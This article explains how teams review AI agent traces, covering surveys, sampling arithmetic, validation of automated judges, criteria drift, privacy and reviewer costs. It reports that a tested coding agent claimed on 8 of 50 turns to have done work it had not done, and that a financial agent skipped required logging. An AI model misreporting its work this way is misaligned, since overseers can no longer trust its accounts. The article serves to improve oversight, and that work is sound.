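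Only 31 of those 86 people answered the optional question about evaluation methods. Twenty-three of them (74%) used human review, 16 (52%) used automated judges and 13 (42%) used fixed rules. People could choose several methods, and 12 of the 16 who used automated judges also used human review. Pan and colleagues write that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the answers show only that these people use it. The category also includes approval, as in one interviewed team where engineers carry out the fixes that the agent recommends.

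The sample of 31 wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would leave the true share using human review anywhere between 57% and 86%. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media, an online course and events for people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. About half of the surveyed agents served a company's own employees, who can easily report a mistake to the people running the agent. Pan and colleagues offer the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

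Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the five that built one, four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. Fourteen teams used models without training them further, and only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the teams therefore had no reward function of their own to correct, so their reviewers' findings would mainly have led to changes in prompts, tools or permissions.

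The agents were also simpler than many are now. In the survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A reviewer has far more to read when a coding agent makes hundreds of tool calls in one session.

### What newer surveys add

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* drew 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. Human review was more common than automated judges, at 60% to 53%. About 89% of organisations had some way to observe what their agents did, but only 52% ran evaluations on test sets. Among those with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for observing and evaluating agents, and nearly two-thirds of respondents worked in technology.

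A survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel collected 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. It found that 73% used human approvals to control their agents. Pan and colleagues' similar figure of 74% answers a different question, so the two don't show whether the use of human evaluation has changed. To change a model's behavior, 80% edited prompts and 22% used reinforcement learning. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a talk on the same survey, reports that informal "vibe review" was still the most common way to evaluate. Yaron, an investor at Amplify, cautions that the results describe the respondents, not the whole industry.

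In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half of 157 enterprises said that in the past year they had released an agent or AI feature that passed internal evaluation and then failed a customer. The survey counts companies, not releases, so the failure rate per release could be much lower. If every company made 20 releases a year, a 3.4% chance of such a failure per release would be enough for about half of them to have had at least one.

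Only 5% of those enterprises fully trusted automated evaluation, yet 66% already let some agent changes go live on it alone or were working towards doing so. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that a similar share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Those figures cover organisations that deploy autonomous agents, which may explain why the July figure is higher than 66%. The drop could reflect a change in opinion or a different mix of respondents.

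Interviews help explain why informal review persists. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from February to May 2025 with 19 people who build products on language models. It argues that quick impressions, or "vibe checks", are a sensible response to unpredictable systems and that teams should make them more systematic instead of replacing them. It also describes teams that gathered plenty of evaluation data but couldn't use it to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model. More review would not have helped those teams until they could trace failures to a cause.

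### Sending doubtful cases to experts

All the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed that used an automated judge also used human reviewers. In the arrangement they describe, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. One team does this for an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment.

The two groups need different weights when the team estimates a failure rate. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 traces, and experts read all of the doubtful ones and 5% of the others:

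| | Judge doubtful | Judge confident |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 900 |
| Traces that experts read | 100 | 45 |
| Failures they find | 30 | 2 |
| Estimated failures in the group | 30 | 40 |

Each trace in the confident sample represents 20 traces, so the estimate is 30 + 2 × 20 = 70 failures in 1,000 traces, or 7%. Without this weighting, dividing the 32 failures by the 145 traces that experts read gives 22%, which is far too high.

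More than half of the estimated failures are in the group the judge was confident about, and the experts have seen only two of them. With so few cases, the true number of failures in that group could be anywhere from about 11 to 133, though the estimate is 40. A team that drops the random sample to save money would lose its only way to find the judge's confident errors, which is where unknown unknowns are.

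The team can use the same numbers to check whether the judge's confidence predicts failure. Here 30% of the doubtful traces failed, compared with about 4% of the confident ones, so it made sense for the experts to focus on the doubtful ones. If the two rates were similar, choosing traces at random would work just as well.

### From free notes to a tested judge

Social scientists often analyse interviews by writing free-form notes and then sorting them into themes. Pan and colleagues did this, with at least three researchers labelling each interview separately before resolving their disagreements. A team can read agent traces the same way.

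For the refund agent, a reviewer who knows the shop's policy might read 100 random traces and write a sentence about anything that went wrong. The reviewer doesn't have a list of categories yet, because that would steer them towards faults the team already expected. The notes should describe what happened rather than give an overall verdict.

Shreya Shankar, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, advises people to keep reading traces until no new kinds of failure appear, according to *Shreya Shankar*, a profile on a site of talk transcripts. Dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of traces read gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next trace will show a new type. If five types have each appeared once in 100 traces, that chance is about 5%. The estimate can't account for faults the reviewer doesn't recognise.

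Next, the reviewer groups similar notes and counts them. Recording the first step that went wrong makes it easier to act on the counts:

| Failure type | Traces out of 100 | First step that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mention the card refund | 9 | Agent ignored the result of the policy lookup |
| Invented a deadline | 6 | Agent's message to the customer |
| Asked for the order number twice | 5 | Order lookup timed out |
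| Refunded the wrong item | 1 | Agent misread the order |

The groups describe behaviour, not suspected causes. The missing card refund and the invented deadline may both come from one line in the prompt, but nobody knows that yet, and fixing one might leave the other. Teams also need to weigh counts against harm. If a repeated question costs a customer $1 worth of time and a wrong refund costs $60 to fix, the one wrong refund matters more than all five repeated questions.

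The team can then write a rubric of yes-or-no questions, each with an example of a pass and a fail. One question might be "Did the agent state a deadline that the policy lookup did not return?" The team can use kappa to find the questions that reviewers disagree about most.

An automated judge can apply the rubric to more traces than people could read, but the team should test it on fresh human labels. If someone has edited the judge's instructions until its output matched the human labels on 40 traces, agreement on those 40 shows little about how it will do on others. Suppose people label 100 new traces, 20 of them show an invented deadline, and the judge catches 16. Its catch rate is 80%, but with 20 bad traces the 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%. Adding more bad traces would narrow that interval faster than adding the same number of random ones.

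The team should also check that the judge follows the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 health conversations that kept each answer the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of the cases involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA, two families of openly available models. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but even random guessing would have changed the verdict about half the time. The verdicts seem to have depended more on a general impression of the answer than on the criterion.

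### Reviewers whose criteria changed as they graded

Reviewers' standards can change as they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced practitioners evaluate a language model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets.

The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built. A language model suggests criteria and writes several automatic checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. It reports coverage, which is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs that they reject. If a user marks 10 of 40 outputs bad, and the checks reject 8 of those and 3 of the 30 good ones, coverage is 80% and the false failure rate is 10%.

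At least five of the nine practitioners changed their criteria while grading. They wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another became unsure whether the model should be allowed to take a name from a hashtag such as "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One practitioner twice marked an output bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

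Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade, but they work out their criteria by grading. The practitioners also had mixed feelings about the result, giving an average of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the automatic checks matched their grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if the sessions had lasted longer than about an hour, because the changes were responses to what the model produced, and a new model or prompt would produce something different. They compare the process to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. The study can't show whether they are right, because it had nine participants, used a substitute task and did not follow a deployed system.

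If criteria keep changing, a fixed rubric will keep missing whatever its writers didn't anticipate, as the interviewing firm's checklist did with its test version. But changing the rubric makes scores hard to compare. Suppose an output names five entities, and each has a 90% chance of being a proper noun. If all five must be proper nouns, 59% of outputs pass. If most of them must be, 99% pass. Changing "all" to "most" in the rubric would therefore look like a large improvement in the model.

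Such a change may also lower the standard. The two practitioners may have realised that "most" was good enough for the task, or they may have got used to a model that couldn't manage "all". The grades are the same either way. Someone who uses the outputs and hasn't spent an hour looking at the model's mistakes is in a better position to decide whether "most" is good enough.

Teams can revise their rubric and still compare scores over time. Pan and colleagues found that teams commonly start with a small set of questions and trusted answers, then add expert-reviewed cases from real use. Shankar and colleagues suggest grading each criterion separately and asking people to regrade when the outputs change. A team can also number each version of its rubric and apply the old and new versions to the same traces. If 30 of 50 old traces pass under the old rubric and 42 pass under the new one, the rubric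 change alone has raised the pass rate by 24 percentage points.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) warns that when a language model revises a rubric used to grade its own family of models, the rubric can take on that family's standards, even if nobody is training anything to score well. The paper proposes testing each edit before accepting it, as a safeguard that still lets the rubric improve. The researchers tried this on 20 series of revisions, only eight of which had human labels.

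### Having experts design tests in advance

In *ProofAgent Harness*, Bousetouane (2026) argues that expert review can't be the main way to evaluate agents, because it is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and a company would have to repeat it for every version of an agent. *Human-on-the-Bridge*, by the same author, describes an alternative in which experts write difficult scenarios, scoring guides and rules for checking traces before testing begins. A language model then plays a difficult user, scores the agent from several points of view and links its findings to the trace. People review only the cases that need human judgment.

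The paper compares the costs. Let *C* be the one-time cost of the experts' preparation, *h* the cost of having a person review one test conversation, *e* the cost of running and scoring it automatically, *r* the share of conversations that still need a person, and *f* the cost of each of those reviews. Preparing tests in advance becomes cheaper after this many conversations:

*N* = *C* / (*h* − *e* − *rf*)

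Suppose preparation costs $20,000, human review costs $50 a conversation, automated testing costs $5 a conversation, and 10% of conversations still need human review. Each automated conversation then saves an average of $50 − $5 − $5 = $40, and the preparation pays for itself after 500 conversations. If half the conversations still need human review, it takes 1,000. But if the experts have to repeat the preparation after every 300 conversations because the agent or their criteria have changed, the savings never cover the cost. The calculation also holds only if automated testing finds what human reviewers would have found.

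Bousetouane tested 47 combinations of agent, subject and testing model, with ten 50-turn conversations for each. The most convincing findings are those a program can check against the trace. One coding agent claimed on 8 of 50 turns to have done something it hadn't, such as updating a note. A financial adviser agent had to log every substantive discussion of money but logged only 10 of 40. Even the second finding depends on a judgement, because somebody or something had to decide which 40 turns were substantive.

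The scores are less reliable. The smallest testing model gave a median of 7.76 out of 10 and the largest gave 6.27. Bousetouane had no human ratings to show which was more accurate. The study also didn't include a version without the experts' material, so it can't show how much that material contributed. The paper lists both comparisons as future work. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which develops the software and would benefit if others replaced routine review with it.

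Expert-written tests and human review of live traces work best together. Experts can write tests only for faults they have thought of, and the practitioners Shankar and colleagues studied discovered many of their criteria by looking at outputs. Reviewers therefore still need to read some live traces to find new faults for the experts to test for.

### Slow outcomes and private data

Experts sometimes have to judge an agent's work before anyone knows how it turned out. A coding agent's program can be compiled and tested within minutes, but an insurance team described by Pan and colleagues learns about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. If a decision takes 30 days and the team updates its agent every two weeks, each result comes from a version that is already two updates old.

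An expert's verdict is then the best early evidence, and the team can check it later against the outcome. Suppose experts approve 200 insurance requests and reject 50, and the team submits all 250. If insurers accept 90% of the requests the experts approved and 85% of those they rejected, the experts' verdicts are a weak predictor of insurers' decisions. The experts might still be right about something else, such as whether the requests were honest.

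Building a good test set can also take months. Pan and colleagues describe two teams that spent that long collecting and labelling data, partly because regulated fields have little public data.

Privacy limits who may read a trace. In the survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. The insurance team's contract bars its model provider from training on patients' records, so the provider can't use those sessions to improve its reward model. In their research, Shankar and colleagues gave practitioners a substitute task because confidentiality agreements might have covered the practitioners' own data.

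Letting users opt out of review protects them but can bias the results. Suppose 30% of users opt out, perhaps because they discuss more sensitive matters, and the agent fails in 6% of their sessions and 2% of everyone else's. The true failure rate is 3.2% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6%), but reviewers will see about 2% however many traces they read. The team could ask some of the users who opted out for permission to review a single session, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

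Removing personal details can also hide an agent's mistakes. If software blanks out every date in the refund agent's traces, reviewers can no longer see that the agent invented a deadline. Shifting all the dates in a trace by the same number of days would hide the customer's details and keep the mistake visible.

### Pay and working conditions

At the interviewing firm that Zhang and Esposito studied, reviewers' pay was $7,806 a month, or about $15 per live recording. The actual cost per recording was lower because the same people also scored recordings of a test version.

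How a company pays reviewers can affect the quality of their work. If it pays $3 a trace, someone who spends ten minutes on each earns $18 an hour, and someone who skims each in four minutes earns $45. Hourly pay removes the reward for skimming, but a strict quota can bring it back. In an eight-hour day without breaks, raising the quota from 40 traces to 60 cuts the time for each from 12 minutes to 8.

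A search that finds more failures can also be much harder on reviewers. Suppose one trace in 200 contains something distressing, such as a user describing abuse. A reviewer who reads 40 random traces a day would see one about once a week. If the company instead sends reviewers traces in which users' moods got worse, and one in ten of those is distressing, the same reviewer would see four a day. A company can reduce the strain by warning reviewers, letting them skip a trace without losing pay, and sharing the worst material among more people, but these measures add to the cost.

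Review also takes time from people with other jobs. In the survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel, 28% named a higher review burden as the main harm from using AI to speed up software development. They were probably thinking of reviewing code more than traces. An earlier survey of teams at Microsoft, which van der Maden and colleagues cite, found that manual testing took 76.6% of the effort.

### A budget for reviewing 1% of sessions

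Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions a week and the company reviews a random 1%, or 1,000 traces. Six trained reviewers earn $25 an hour, and an expert costs $100 an hour. The rates and times below are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own:

| Task | Assumption | Hours a week | Cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal data | 1,000 traces, 1 minute each | 17 | $417 |
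| First reading | 1,000 traces, 10 minutes each | 167 | $4,167 |
| Second reading, to measure agreement | 100 traces, 10 minutes each | 17 | $417 |
| Expert review of difficult cases | 150 traces, 20 minutes each | 50 | $5,000 |
| Meeting to discuss the criteria | Six reviewers and one expert, 1 hour | 7 | $250 |
| Total | | 257 | $10,250 |

This comes to about $533,000 a year, or $10.25 for each trace the team reviews and 10 cents for each session the agent handles. The expert does a fifth of the work and accounts for half the cost. Having experts read all 1,000 traces at 20 minutes each would cost about $33,000 a week.

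The total depends heavily on the length of the traces. If each one takes an hour to read instead of ten minutes, and the other times stay the same, the weekly cost rises to about $33,000. The budget leaves out software, recruitment, management and the engineers who fix the problems reviewers find.

An automated judge that costs 5 cents a session could score all 100,000 for another $5,000. The company might then have people read the 700 traces the judge is least sure about and 300 random ones. This would probably find more failures, but the smaller random sample would give a less precise estimate of how often the agent fails when the judge is confident.

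The choice of 1% is arbitrary, because precision depends on the number of traces reviewed and hardly at all on their share of the total. If the agent fails in 5% of sessions, a random sample of 1,000 estimates that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and a sample of 250 to within 2.7. A company that needs only a rough weekly figure could skip most of the reading. A company with 1,000 sessions a week would review only ten traces at 1%, and would learn very little from them.

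A rare fault that occurs in one session in 10,000 would appear in the sample about once every ten weeks, after the company had spent around $100,000. If reviewers miss half of the failures, they will report a rate of about 2.5% instead of 5%, no matter how many traces they read.
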